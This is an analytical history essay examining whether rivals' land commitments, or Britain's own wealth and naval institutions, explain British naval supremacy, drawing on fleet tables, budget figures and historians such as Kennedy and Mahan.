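# Did European land rivalries make nineteenth-century British naval supremacy possible?

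## Britain, its rivals and the balance at sea, 1815–1914

Britain had the strongest navy in the world from 1815, when the wars against Napoleon ended, to the early twentieth century. For much of that time it had what historians call naval mastery, a lead so large that no likely combination of enemies could contest control of the main sea routes. In a war, a state with naval mastery can keep its merchant ships sailing to India or the Americas while its enemy's ships stay in port.

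Historians disagree about why Britain's naval lead lasted. One explanation, which Paul Kennedy made widely known, is that Britain's rivals had to spend first on armies against one another. Other explanations are British wealth and naval institutions, peace in Europe and British diplomacy, or the weak motive that other states had for opposing a power whose strength lay at sea. Weighing these explanations requires knowing who the rivals were, which states they bordered and how large the fleets were.

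### The great powers and their frontiers

Five great powers settled the peace at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15. Gale (2024), in *British Grand Strategy & the European Balance of Power*, lists them as Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia and, despite its defeat, France. All except Britain had a strong neighbour on land.

France, Prussia, Austria and Russia were continental powers, meaning great powers with strong neighbours across a land border. France had Spain behind the Pyrenees, Belgium and the German states to the north and east, and the Italian states to the south-east. Spain and Belgium posed little danger. Prussia posed more, because from 1815 it held land on the Rhine that touched the French border, and in 1871 it drew most of the other German states into a single German Empire. Prussia was the most exposed of the five great powers, with France to the west, Austria to the south and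 Russia to the east, and the new empire had the same three neighbours. Austria bordered Prussia, Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and from the 1860s a united Italy. Russia bordered Prussia and Austria in the west and the Ottomans in the south. Its Asian frontiers were far longer, but the states across them were weaker for most of the century.

The Channel separated Britain from France, its nearest strong neighbour, so no army could march to London as the Prussians marched to Paris in 1870. This position is called insularity, meaning that a state has no land border with a strong neighbour and can therefore rely mainly on its navy for home defence. Ross (2018), in *Nationalism, Geopolitics, and Naval Expansionism*, observes that this security let Britain put the navy first in its defence budget. Insularity applied to the home islands but not to the empire. Canada had a long land border with the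 United States, and as Britain conquered India and Russia pushed into Central Asia, Britain and Russia competed for influence in the lands between.

Late in the century, the United States, which bordered only Canada and Mexico, and Japan, an island state, also became naval powers. Even so, the naval historian Andrew Lambert, in 1914-1918-online's *Sea Power* (2014), counts the British Empire as the only true sea power among the great powers of 1914, meaning a state whose security, trade and identity all depend mainly on the sea. In his view, sea power was one strategy among several for the others.

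### How to measure a navy

The simplest way to measure naval strength is to count capital ships, the largest fighting ships. At first these were wooden ships of the line, then ironclads (steam warships with iron armour), then steel battleships. Britain had 214 ships of the line in 1815 and 58 in 1835, according to *The Anatomy of Panic* (O'Shea, 2017), but these totals don't show how many could have fought within a month. The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, had hoped to keep 100, but it wanted most of them in reserve, without full crews, and the wooden hulls decayed. Counts of steel ships could also mislead, because they included ships still waiting for guns. In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister for the navy, admitted to the House of Commons that some new ships had waited months for their guns and others years, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

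Ship counts can also suddenly stop being a good measure of naval strength. When France began to build ironclads in 1858, Britain's many wooden capital ships became much less valuable, and Britain soon stopped building them.

Tonnage partly corrects for differences in ship size. It is measured here by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. In *Power at Sea*, Crisher and Souva used this measure to build a dataset of the world's navies from 1865 to 2011, and *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends it to 2025. Crisher and Souva would have preferred an index that included guns, armour, speed and other features, but they judged that no single number could capture them all. They thought counting guns would be worse than using tonnage, because an 8-inch gun is not equal to a 12-inch one. They accept that tonnage does not measure how well a fleet would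 fight.

Old ships are the main problem in comparing fleets by tonnage, because an obsolete ironclad weighs as much as it did when new. Crisher and Souva therefore use stricter criteria for later years. They count any warship of at least 1,000 tons up to 1879, but from 1880 to 1905 they require at least 2,000 tons and a gun of at least five inches. American naval intelligence used an age limit instead. Its table for 1907, which Scientific American's *Warship Tonnage of the Principal Naval Powers* printed that December, left out ships more than twenty years old unless a navy had rebuilt and rearmed them since 1900.

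A subtler bias overstates British strength. Hamilton pointed out in 1889 that most European warships spent peacetime in the Baltic, the Black Sea or the Mediterranean, while British ships had to cross oceans and so had to carry more coal. Part of a British ship's weight therefore provided range rather than firepower. Hamilton was asking for money at the time, but his engineering point is sound.

Spending figures are a better measure of naval effort than of strength. O'Shea reports that British naval spending rose from £4.2 million in 1831 to £8 million in 1847, and French spending from £3 million to £5 million. Hamilton warned against reading too much into any one year, because a navy can gain most in a year of low spending, when ships it paid for earlier come into service. Building speed also matters, because an unfinished ship provides no defence. Hamilton told the Commons that a French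 battleship took nearly ten years to complete, whereas the British dockyards had just finished the *Trafalgar*, the largest warship yet built in Britain, in three years and three months.

A related figure is the naval share, the fraction of a state's military budget that goes to its navy. A state that spends £20 million on its army and £10 million on its navy has a naval share of one third. The share reflects a state's priorities but cannot be used to rank fleets, since a rich state with a small share may still spend more on its navy than a poor state with a large one.

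Counting naval personnel takes account of ships without crews, but it can also mislead about which navy was stronger. According to Ross, France had nearly twice as many sailors and marines as Britain in the early 1860s, yet by the middle of the decade it had given up trying to overtake the British fleet.

The people who compiled contemporary tables of naval strength often had an interest in the result, so the tables need to be read with caution. Keeling, in a 2018 thesis on British liberal internationalism, argues that the campaigners who won more money for the navy in 1889 did so partly by misrepresenting how strong it already was.

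### The century in outline

Kennedy (2017), in *The sea and seapower within the international system*, writes that France and Russia were the first to challenge Britain at sea, followed by the United States and Germany.

In 1815 the powers at Vienna tried to restore a balance of power in which no state could dominate the others. Napoleon's France had come close to doing so, and it took a coalition to defeat it. Parliament expected large savings from the peace, and the navy shrank.

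Between 1844 and 1852, Britain went through three invasion scares, all about France. The first followed a pamphlet in which the Prince de Joinville, a son of the French king, argued that steam warships would let France match the Royal Navy. O'Shea notes that British readers overlooked Joinville's frank account of French weakness. Lord Palmerston, soon to be foreign secretary again, told the Commons in 1845 that steam had made the Channel "nothing more than a river passable by a steam bridge". The second scare came in 1847–48, when newspapers published a gloomy letter by the Duke of Wellington about British defences. The third came in 1852, after Louis-Napoleon, nephew of the first Napoleon, had seized power in Paris.

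In the Crimean War (1854–1856), Britain and France fought together against Russia to protect the Ottoman Empire. British naval spending rose from about £6.5 million a year before the war to £19 million in 1855. It then settled near £10 million, which O'Shea describes as the effective peacetime ceiling until the 1880s.

In 1858 France ordered six ironclads, and in 1860 it commissioned the first, the *Gloire*. Another invasion scare followed in Britain. The British responded by building larger ironclads, with iron hulls rather than the wooden hulls the French had used, and regained their lead within a few years.

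**1870–1871.** Prussia and its German allies defeated France and founded the German Empire.

In 1889 Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, a programme of 70 ships, including ten battleships, at a cost of £21.5 million. Lord George Hamilton, the First Lord of the Admiralty, planned to have all of them ready by April 1894. The Act followed public alarms about the navy in 1884 and 1888, and a third alarm in 1893 led to another programme.

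In 1898 and 1900, the German parliament passed two Navy Laws that committed the country to a large battle fleet. Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

War broke out in 1914, with Britain, France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Lambert writes that by December the Allies, unlike Germany, could draw on Chilean nitrates, Argentine beef and Australian wheat.

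In 1922 Britain signed the Washington Treaty, which limited the main navies and allowed the United States a battle fleet equal to Britain's.

### The two-power standard

British governments settled on the two-power standard to decide how large a fleet they needed. Under this rule, the fleet should at least equal the next two largest navies combined. If the second-largest navy had 20 battleships and the third-largest had 15, Britain needed at least 35.

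The two-power standard was older than its formal adoption in 1889. After 1815 the Admiralty hoped for 100 ships of the line, which it justified as enough for security against any two other naval powers. When Hamilton introduced the programme of 1889, he said he had found in his predecessors' speeches the same idea that the navy should "at least be equal to the naval strength of any two other countries". He also saw that the same rule had become more expensive, because earlier ministers had faced only one considerable naval power in Europe, whereas by 1889 four or five nations were spending heavily on their fleets.

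The rule was less precise than it sounds. Churchill Archives Centre describes it as a fleet larger than the next two, which is stricter than Hamilton's "equal". It adds that contemporaries took the two to be France and Russia, with the United States as a future possibility. According to Roger Parkinson's *The Late Victorian Navy*, the historian Arthur Marder held that fear of a Franco-Russian alliance created the political climate for the Act.

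The measure used for the rule also changed. In 1890 Hamilton spoke of equality in "fighting power" by 1894, according to Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*. In 1904 a later minister told the Commons that the standard concerned only battleships, and Hansard (1904) prints this answer beside a count of every battleship begun since 1889. The New Zealand Electronic Text Collection (NZETC) reproduces a table for 1893 from Lord Brassey's *Naval Annual*, a yearly reference book, as *Naval Strength of England, France, and Russia, Ships Built and Building*. The table below sets these figures beside the tonnage totals for 1907 and O'Shea's spending figures for an earlier date, which cover only one rival. The last column shows the British figure divided by the rivals' total, so 1.00 or more meets the standard.

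| Date | Measure | Britain | Rivals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Naval spending (O'Shea) | £8 million | France alone: £5 million | 1.60 |
| 1893 | First-class battleships, complete or under construction (NZETC) | 35 ships, 367,300 tons | France and Russia: 27 ships, 287,505 tons | 1.28 by tonnage |
| 1893 | All battleships and coast-defence ships (NZETC) | 60 ships, 504,020 tons | France and Russia: 93 ships, 550,944 tons | 0.91 by tonnage |
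| 1904 | Battleships begun since 1889 (Hansard) | 50 | Germany and Russia: 53 | 0.94 |
| 1907 | Total warship tonnage in service (Scientific American) | 1,633,116 | United States and France: 1,220,695 | 1.34 |

The two rows for 1893 describe the same fleets. Britain passes the test on first-class battleships alone but fails it when the count includes the small ships that France and Russia kept to guard their own coasts. Those ships could not have fought for the Atlantic, so the first row is the better guide to naval mastery, but a campaigner who wanted to cause alarm could cite the second.

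The 1904 row leaves out everything begun before 1889 and includes ships still under construction, so it reflects the pace of building more than the strength of the fleets that year. The comparison also depends on which rivals are counted. Against France and Russia, which were allies by then, the British figure would be 50 to 48. Britain's apparently comfortable ratio in 1907 would have fallen to 1.13 if every navy had finished the ships it then had under construction. The 1907 total also gives full weight to battleships that HMS *Dreadnought*, a faster and more heavily armed design, had just outclassed. Crisher and Souva begin a new naval period in 1906 because they start one when the leading type of warship loses its dominance.

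### What kind of cause?

Kennedy's explanation depends on continental distraction, in which a rival diverts money and attention from its navy to defending or expanding its land frontiers. Distraction can be active, during a war or crisis on land, as it was for France in 1870 with Prussian armies on its soil. It can also be standing, when a state at peace has to keep an army fit to meet its neighbours, as France did every year after 1871.

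The claim that European land rivalries caused British naval supremacy could mean several things. One is that the rivalries were necessary, meaning Britain would not have been supreme without them. If so, a France or Germany facing no threat on its land borders would have built enough ships to end British supremacy, and Britain could not have built enough in reply.

A cause is sufficient if it brings about the effect whatever else is true. If land rivalries among the other European powers were sufficient for British naval supremacy, Britain would have ruled the sea with any budget and any shipyards as long as those rivalries lasted. One other country with no great fleet, despite having equally distracted rivals, would refute that.

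The weakest claim is that distraction on land was one of several causes of British naval supremacy. On this reading, Britain would have led at sea anyway, largely because of its money, shipyards and diplomacy, but the continent's quarrels made that lead larger, cheaper or longer.

Europe's land rivalries may have kept other navies smaller without being necessary to British supremacy at sea. If France spent money on its army that it would otherwise have spent on ships, its fleet was smaller as a result, but British yards might still have outbuilt a larger one. Showing that the rivalries were necessary therefore requires evidence of both what rivals would have built if their land frontiers had been safe and what Britain could have built in response. The answers may differ by period, since Britain faced one serious naval competitor in the 1850s and several by 1900.

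## The case that rivals' armies made Britain's naval lead possible

British ministers argued about the link between land wars and sea power long before historians did. By the middle of the eighteenth century Britain was paying for other states' armies, and the ministers who wanted the money had to explain how soldiers in Germany helped a country that relied on its navy.

### Newcastle, Pitt and the price of allies

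The Duke of Newcastle, a secretary of state for thirty years, explained the reasoning in a letter to his fellow minister Lord Hardwicke. "France will outdo us at sea when they have nothing to fear by land", he wrote. He argued that the navy should therefore protect Britain's alliances on the continent, and that the allies would help Britain stay superior at sea "by diverting the expense of France".

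Kennedy dates the letter to 1742, but 1749 is far more likely. Newcastle wrote it to win over Hardwicke and the prime minister, Henry Pelham, to a plan for paying German princes in peacetime. *The Duke of Newcastle and the Imperial Election Plan, 1749-1754* (1967) cites letters from Newcastle to Hardwicke in August and September 1749, and dates Pelham's grudging acceptance of such payments to early 1750. The date affects the letter's meaning because Britain was sending troops to a European war in 1742 but was at peace in 1749. Newcastle therefore wanted allies strong enough to make France keep up a large army even in peacetime. A review in Times Higher Education adds that by 1748 he feared a purely naval policy would leave the French free to build up their fleet.

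The plan needed allies who would stay loyal once paid and who could hold off a French army, and Britain had trouble with both requirements. It offered several German princes money to help elect the Austrian heir, Joseph, as the next Holy Roman Emperor. France then promised one of them the same £40,000 that Britain and the Dutch had offered, and also agreed to pay the arrears on some older subsidies. This diverted some French money, but the sum was small compared with the cost of a fleet. In 1756 Austria changed sides and allied with France.

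Weak allies were as much of a problem as disloyal ones, because a land war helped Britain at sea only as long as France did not win it. By 1748 Britain had won control of the sea, but French armies were overrunning the Low Countries. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan discusses that year's peace in *The Influence of Sea Power Upon History, 1660-1783* (1890), which became a standard text on sea power. In the chapter on the Seven Years War, he concludes that Britain made peace because Holland would otherwise have fallen, and that it gave up its control of the sea to save its ally. In "The Winning of Wars, 1660–1763", part of his 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, Kennedy similarly argues that Britain's capture of Louisbourg, the French fortress near the mouth of the St Lawrence, was worth little if France could conquer the Low Countries in exchange.

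Grygiel (2021), in *The Limits of Sea Power*, lists support for allies on land among the usual ways sea powers cope with their limits, but warns that such methods reduce those limits without removing them.

William Pitt, who directed the British war effort from 1757, had earlier spoken fiercely against spending money on Hanover, the German state that George II also ruled. In office he paid for a large army to defend it and for the armies of Frederick the Great of Prussia. He justified the cost by saying that he would win America in Germany. His exact words are uncertain because Parliament kept no official record of its debates. Schumann, in *British Foreign Policy during Seven Years War*, writes that ministers sold the public on "winning America in Germany". An older account reports, without quoting Pitt directly, that he assured his countrymen he would conquer America for them in Germany.

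Pitt's claim concerned soldiers as well as money. According to the review in Times Higher Education, the forces that Britain supplied or paid for in 1742–48 and 1756–60 tied down much larger numbers of French troops in central Europe. But few of those troops could have reached Canada anyway, because the British blockade kept France from adequately reinforcing its colonies. The German war probably helped Britain more by using up money that France could have spent on a fleet able to break the blockade.

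### Louis XIV's wars and the French fleet

Mahan turned the ministers' reasoning into a general rule. A nation "neither forced to defend itself by land nor induced to seek extension" by land has an advantage over any nation with a land frontier, because it can direct all its efforts at the sea. France under Louis XIV, who reigned until 1715, was an example. For a time Louis had a larger and better-equipped navy than the English and the Dutch. But in *Critical Discussion of the Maritime War of 1778*, a later chapter of the same book, Mahan describes the king's ambition as "always directed to continental extension" and his naval power as "ephemeral".

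Fleet sizes fit this description. In Kennedy's table of navies, France had 120 ships of the line in 1689 and England had 100. By 1739 France had 50 and Britain had 124. Louis XIV's army, by contrast, had grown from 97,000 men in 1666 to 350,000 by 1710.

France's naval decline began during the Nine Years War (1689–1697). In 1692 the English and Dutch destroyed part of the French fleet at La Hougue. The French government then cut funding for its battle fleet and encouraged privateers, armed private ships that raided enemy merchant ships. An essay on the website Weapons and Warfare reports that French naval shipbuilding slowed sharply in 1695–97 and stopped altogether in 1707, during the next war. Defeat and a shortage of money both pushed France toward privateering, which was cheaper than rebuilding the fleet.

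According to the same essay, in the wars between 1689 and 1713 France spent only one eighth as much on its navy as on its army, whereas Britain spent seven eighths as much on its navy as on its own and allied armies. The website doesn't give the budgets behind these fractions, so they are best treated as rough. The essay is unsigned, but the original is probably the historian Michael Duffy's "The Foundations of British Naval Power" (1980). *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* sums up Duffy's explanation of British supremacy as finance, aggression and national commitment, and all three appear throughout the website's text.

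France spent one eighth as much on its navy as on its army, so the navy received one ninth of the total, or 11 per cent. Britain spent seven eighths as much on its navy as on its army and payments to allies combined, which gave the navy seven fifteenths, or 47 per cent. Britain therefore gave its navy about four times as large a share as France did, even while paying for armies abroad.

Newcastle thought that fear kept French money on land, while Mahan blamed Louis's ambition. If Newcastle was right, a France with harmless neighbours would have built more ships, but if Mahan was right, it might have conquered those neighbours instead. Louis had a good deal of choice. He invaded the Spanish Netherlands in 1667, when Spain was weak and his other neighbours were busy elsewhere, and they united against him largely because of his own conquests.

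The Diplomat's *The Land, the Sea, and History* (2012) accepts that a continental state endangers itself if it neglects its land defences, but argues that this constraint does not determine its future as a naval power. It can still build a fleet that causes serious trouble for the leading navy, even if it never takes command of the sea.

France's recovery after Louis's death only partly supports Newcastle's view. France had no major land war between 1714 and 1733, and it did well in the one that followed, yet it had only 50 ships of the line in 1739. One reason was that Louis's wars had left the state so indebted that interest alone equalled its normal revenue. France was also Britain's ally from 1716 to 1731, and so had less reason to build against it. Peace on land was not enough to produce a large fleet, though debts from past land wars could still limit the navy long after the fighting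 ended.

Even so, a small French fleet could disrupt British operations when it did not have to compete with a land war for resources. *Conclusion: The Peace and British Naval Power* (2023) gives an example from September 1740, when Britain was at war with Spain and France was still neutral. French squadrons from Brest and Toulon sailed for the West Indies, and British ministers had to delay their own expedition there to strengthen its escort. If the French and Spanish had joined forces, even Jamaica would have been in danger.

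That December, Frederick the Great invaded the Austrian province of Silesia, and within months France had joined a war in Germany. Black (1990), in *Anglo-French Relations in the Mid-Eighteenth Century 1740-1756*, thinks it unclear what France would have done otherwise, and doubts that the structure of international politics does much to settle the question. On this view, France turned back to land war because a young king gambled and its elderly minister, Cardinal Fleury, came under pressure to respond. Long land borders made such a turn possible but did not determine when it would happen.

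### Two wars compared

Supporters of the argument often compare two wars. In the Seven Years War (1756–1763), France fought in Germany as well as overseas, and lost Canada to Britain. From 1778 to 1783 France fought Britain again but kept out of Germany, and Britain lost thirteen of its American colonies.

France could have avoided fighting in Germany in 1756, because Austria, its old enemy on land, had just become its ally. Kennedy notes that some Frenchmen wanted to fight Britain only at sea and in the colonies, but the government preferred to strike at Hanover, and France also joined Austria and Russia in their war against Prussia. By 1760, according to Weapons and Warfare, France was spending £7 million on its army and could spare only £500,000 for its navy. At the height of the war Britain had more than 120 ships of the line. It blockaded France's Atlantic ports and kept a second force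 off Toulon. In 1759 it won the battles of Lagos and Quiberon Bay, which ended France's plans to invade Britain.

When Austria and Prussia went to war over Bavaria in 1778, France stayed out, although it was still Austria's ally, and supported the American rebels instead. Spain joined France in 1779, and Britain declared war on the Dutch at the end of 1780. In the summer of 1779 a combined French and Spanish fleet of about 66 ships of the line entered the Channel under a plan to land troops at Portsmouth or on the Isle of Wight. The invasion failed, but in 1781 a French fleet off Chesapeake Bay prevented the Royal Navy from rescuing the British army at Yorktown, which then surrendered.

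This table gives the number of ships of the line from Kennedy's 1987 book. As before, a ratio below 1.00 means Britain had fewer ships than its opponents combined.

| Date | Britain | Opponents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1756 | 105 | France: 70 | 1.50 |
| 1779 | 90 | France alone: 63 | 1.43 |
| 1779 | 90 | France and Spain: 111 | 0.81 |
| 1779, adding the Dutch, who were not yet at war | 90 | France, Spain and the Dutch Republic: 131 | 0.69 |

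These totals support the argument less well than the results of the wars do. Against France alone, Britain's lead was almost the same in 1779 as in 1756. Spain, which had stayed neutral for most of the earlier war, turned that lead into a deficit with its 48 ships. A minister in 1779 could reasonably have blamed the deficit on the number of Britain's enemies at sea rather than on the absence of a war in Germany.

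However, fleet totals from the start of a war do not show how the war affected each fleet. Mahan describes the French navy as ruined by the later years of the Seven Years War, when the army was taking nearly all the money. It recovered in the peace that followed, and part of an epilogue in Dull's *The French Navy and the Seven Years' War* covers how the Duc de Choiseul, France's chief minister, rebuilt it. In the American war, by contrast, France kept large fleets active overseas for five years. Active distraction is a good explanation for why the French navy held up better in that war, though it does not explain the ratios at the outset.

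In a Spectator review of a book by the historian Brendan Simms, Ben Wilson draws the much stronger lesson that British sea power did well only while the other powers were occupied on land. He adds that Britain could not rely on this happening without its help. There are several reasons to doubt the word "only".

France also fought on land in the 1740s, and that war ended in a draw. Black observes that Britain committed relatively more of its own army to the continent then than in the Seven Years War, when it did far better. His comparison does not refute Newcastle, whose argument concerned how much France spent rather than how many soldiers Britain sent. But the earlier war shows that France could be fighting on land without Britain winning at sea.

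Black also attributes British mastery by 1763 to other causes, including naval administration, planning, financial strength and Spanish neutrality. Luck mattered too, especially in the two battles of 1759. He thinks historians have usually exaggerated the naval threat to Britain in the next war. France and Spain were taking advantage of Britain's trouble in America, and hoped mainly to make Britain return what it had won earlier.

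From 1775 Britain was also distracted by a land war of its own, 3,000 miles from home, which the navy had to supply. Both sides were therefore in different positions in the two wars, because Britain had acquired a continental commitment just as France escaped its own.

Poor British decisions also contributed to the crisis. In the chapter on the maritime war in Europe, Mahan blames the British for failing to use their superiority over the French before the Spanish arrived in 1779. The Channel fleet had more than forty ships of the line. The French left Brest in haste, 4,000 men short, because they feared that the British would stop them from meeting the Spanish fleet. A better-run Admiralty might have prevented the crisis even without a war in Germany.

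It's also difficult to separate cause from effect. The navy protected British trade, which funded the taxes and loans that paid for Britain's allies. Choiseul thought that colonies, trade and sea power decided the balance on the continent, because Austria, Russia and Prussia could not go to war without money from the trading powers. If he was right, Britain's lead at sea was partly responsible for the land wars that distracted France and supposedly made that lead possible. The lead and the wars could have reinforced each other, but then the wars were not an independent cause.

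Finally, even when France was safe on land, it could not afford a large naval buildup for long. Late in the eighteenth century it built a fleet that could challenge Britain alongside allies, but Weapons and Warfare links that effort to the financial collapse that led to the Revolution. This weakens the argument that a France safe on land would have overtaken Britain at sea.

The comparison suggests that a land war could deprive the French navy of resources, and that France was a more dangerous enemy when it had no land war to fight. It does not establish that France alone would have ended British superiority, or that Britain would have lost in 1778–83 if Spain had remained neutral.

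### What Kennedy wrote

The main thesis of Kennedy's first book on the subject, *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), is economic. On its page for the book, Penguin summarises it as challenging the idea that the British are natural sailors and arguing that their strength at sea has always depended on their economic growth. Rasor similarly describes it as a survey in which a lagging economy dragged the Royal Navy down. Kennedy also took part in the old debate between "continental" and "maritime" strategists over whether Britain should fight its wars with armies in Europe or with ships overseas.

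In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, Paul Kennedy makes the continental case most strongly for the years before 1815. He quotes the Duke of Newcastle with approval and argues that France repeatedly tried to be both a land power and a sea power, and succeeded at neither. The exception was the war of 1778–83, the only one in which France humiliated Britain. In his judgement, diverting French money to war on land was expensive, but it usually prevented France from sustaining an attack on British trade and from dominating the continent so completely that it could threaten an invasion.

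The second danger was that France would control the Low Countries and western Germany, and so have their shipyards and revenues as well as its own. This had little to do with how France divided its budget. British money spent on allies helped guard against this danger, even in years when it did not reduce French naval spending.

Kennedy is more cautious about the nineteenth century. Under the heading *Britain as Hegemon?*, he cites "the equilibrium between the continental Great Powers", which generally lasted for six decades after 1815, to explain why the mid-Victorians thought they had no need to send a large army to Europe. He does not say that this equilibrium kept the French or Russian fleets small.

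A few paragraphs later, he notes that no country or combination of countries seriously challenged British control of the sea in the eighty years after the Battle of Trafalgar (1805). At times, he thinks, the Royal Navy was probably as powerful as the next three or four navies together. He mentions French invasion scares, Russian shipbuilding and large American frigates, but says only that each challenge "faded swiftly". The surrounding pages deal mostly with British industry, trade and finance. He also explains later dangers largely in economic terms, saying that railways and factories helped large land-based states use resources that had been hard to reach.

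The claim that land rivalries made British supremacy possible combines the diversion of French money before 1815 with the balance between the continental powers afterwards, which Kennedy treats separately. Connecting them is reasonable but needs its own evidence. Britain brought about much of the eighteenth-century diversion by subsidizing continental armies. After 1815 it paid very little for them, so if land rivalries still helped Britain at sea, they did so largely without British money.

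Other historians' remarks about a lack of rivals also need careful reading. In The Spectator Australia, Jonathan Boff concludes from N. A. M. Rodger's history of the navy that British success was "principally the result of lack of competition". His explanation for that lack differs from the thesis attributed to Kennedy. Boff writes that economic challengers capable of sustaining a military threat emerged only after Germany had unified and the United States had reunited. On this account, earlier rivals were too poor to compete, whatever they had to spend on their armies.

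### The argument as arithmetic

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much work distraction has to do. Let Britain have a military budget *B*, of which it spends a share *s* on its navy. Suppose that it faces two equal rivals, each with a military budget *R* and a naval share *r*. Britain spends *sB* on its navy, and the rivals together spend 2*rR*. Britain matches them if

*sB* ≥ 2*rR*, or equivalently *B*/*R* ≥ 2*r*/*s*.

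The right-hand side is the smallest military budget with which Britain can match two rival great powers at sea, as a multiple of one rival's military budget. As a hypothetical example, suppose that being an island lets Britain spend 60 per cent of its military budget on its navy, so *s* = 0.6, while its rivals have to guard their borders and spend only 25 per cent on theirs, so *r* = 0.25. Britain then needs 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, of one rival's budget, so it can match both navies while spending less on its forces overall than either rival.

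If both rivals felt safe on land and raised their naval share to 50 per cent, Britain would need a budget 1.67 times (1/0.6) that of one rival, twice as much as before. With each rival spending £40 million on its forces, the British budget would have to rise from about £33 million to about £67 million. If Britain could not pay that, it would lose its lead, so its rivals' distraction on land would have been necessary. Otherwise, the distraction would have been helpful but not necessary.

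The rough fractions for 1689–1713 illustrate how large the effect could be. Britain spent about 47 per cent of its military budget on its navy, and France about 11 per cent. At those shares, Britain could have matched France's naval spending with a military budget about 24 per cent the size of France's. It would have needed about 48 per cent to match two such rivals combined.

The formula can also describe the competing explanations. British wealth raises *B*, and insularity raises *s*. Diplomacy changes the number of rivals, which is set at 2 in the formula and strongly affects the result. With the same illustrative shares of 0.6 and 0.25, Britain needs only 0.42 of a rival's budget to match one opponent, but 1.25 times that budget to match three. Spain's entry into the war in 1779 added a rival in this way. Kennedy's equilibrium after 1815 seems to act mainly through *s*, since he uses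 it to explain why Britain could do without a large army. Continental distraction, in the sense relevant here, lowers *r*.

But a lower *r* does not always mean fewer ships. Suppose one of the rivals with a £40 million budget spends £30 million on its army and £10 million on its navy. The threat on its border disappears, so it cuts the army to £10 million and lowers taxes. Its naval share doubles to 50 per cent, but it still spends £10 million on ships, and Britain needs no more money than before. Distraction limits a fleet only if the state would otherwise have spent some of the army's money at sea. Evidence about actual naval spending is therefore needed alongside evidence about naval shares.

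By the same reasoning, a subsidy to an ally helped Britain at sea if each pound made France move more than a pound from ships to soldiers. Britain paid Frederick the Great £675,000 a year from 1757 to 1760, a little under a tenth of the £7 million that France was spending on its army in 1760. If France would otherwise have put at least a tenth of that army spending into its navy, the subsidy was worth paying for its effect at sea alone. The full cost was higher, because Britain also paid for the army that protected Hanover, which was there partly to save the king's German lands.

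Two simplifications are more serious. The formula treats a pound as buying the same naval power everywhere, although a state with better dockyards gets more for its money. It also compares a single year's spending, which Hamilton warned against. Suppose a state's ships last twenty years and it replaces a twentieth of them each year. If it then doubles its rate of building, its fleet will be only 25 per cent larger after five years and will take twenty years to double. Cuts can reduce naval power much faster, because a government can send crews home and leave ships in harbour. France did this routinely in the eighteenth century, so its crews had less practice at sea.

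### What the argument predicts

If continental distraction really held rival fleets down, four things should follow:

- When a threat on land eases, the rival should spend more on its navy within a few years. The increase should appear in money as well as in the naval share, and the fleet should grow more slowly.
- When the threat returns, naval spending should fall, and a war on land should reduce it fastest of all.
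- Among states of similar wealth, those with safer land frontiers should spend a larger share of their military budgets on ships.
- Britain's lead should be under most pressure when two or more strong rivals are safe on land at the same time.

The first two predictions are the most useful because they compare the same state at different times. France and Germany differed in wealth, government and overseas trade, so a difference between their fleets could have many causes. If the French fleet repeatedly grew in quiet years and shrank after war scares on the Rhine, that pattern would be harder to attribute to other causes.

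It would count against the argument if a rival enlarged its fleet while its neighbours were becoming more dangerous, unless its total budget had grown enough to pay for both an army and a navy. In that case, *R* in the formula would have risen faster than *r* fell. If a rival was safe on land and still built few ships, something else was holding it back. After 1715 that was probably debt and the alliance with Britain, and in other cases it might be a government that saw no point in challenging the Royal Navy.

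Timing can separate these possibilities. If ministers ordered the ships before the land threat eased, the easing cannot explain the order. If they cut the naval budget the same year they called up more soldiers, and said they needed the money for the army, distraction is a much better explanation than defeat at sea or a loss of interest.

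## The case that Britain's own wealth and naval institutions were enough

Britain might have led at sea even if France and Russia had spent less on their armies and more on their fleets. Supporters of this view note that Britain spent only a small share of its income on its forces, and that it had the lenders, dockyards and seamen to turn more money into more ships. Some economists add that naval war favours the side already ahead.

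### How much Britain could have spent

In *Britain as Hegemon?*, Paul Kennedy puts Britain's share of world manufacturing at 1.9 per cent in 1760, 9.5 per cent in 1830 and 19.9 per cent in 1860. Around 1860 Britain had 2 per cent of the world's people but produced 53 per cent of the world's iron and half its coal. It used five times as much energy from coal and other modern fuels as either the United States or Germany, six times as much as France and 155 times as much as Russia. By those ratios, the four countries combined used less than three fifths as much as Britain.

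Britain's gross national product, the total value of what its people produced in a year, was probably never the largest in the world. China's was larger because it had far more people. But peasants eat most of what they grow, so a state can tax little of it, whereas British industry produced a surplus that the state could tax.

The British state spent very little of that surplus on its forces. Kennedy puts average defence spending at about £15 million a year in the 1840s and no more than £27 million in the 1860s, when GNP was about £1 billion. For more than fifty years after 1815, the army and navy together cost only 2 or 3 per cent of GNP, a far smaller share than in the eighteenth or twentieth century.

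Britain spent so little of its income on defence that a small increase in taxes or borrowing could have paid for a much larger fleet. In the 1860s, 1 per cent of GNP was about £10 million, roughly what the navy cost in a year. If Parliament had raised defence spending from 2.7 to 3.7 per cent of GNP and given the navy all the extra money, the naval budget would have roughly doubled.

An extra 1 per cent of GNP can also be measured in ships. Greg Kennedy's *Maritime Strength and the British Economy, 1840-1850* (1997) puts the cost of a steam-driven 120-gun ship of the line in the late 1840s at £171,735, plus at least £12,000 for its guns. If £15 million was 2 or 3 per cent of GNP in that decade, an extra 1 per cent was between £5 million and £7.5 million. A year of that spending would have paid for 27 to 40 such ships. France had 26 ships of the line under construction in 1840.

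Britain drew on this reserve during the Crimean War, when it nearly tripled its naval spending within about two years. It also had plenty of savings to borrow. Britons invested about £75 million a year abroad between 1870 and 1875, several times the navy's annual cost.

The navy's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which began in 1816, is further evidence that Britain had naval capacity to spare. The campaign did nothing to protect Britain from France or Russia, yet at its peak in 1845 it took 4,445 men, 13 per cent of the navy's manpower, according to David's review of *The Price of Victory*, N. A. M. Rodger's 2024 history of the navy from 1815 to 1945. If the government had feared for its control of the Channel, it would probably have brought some of those men home.

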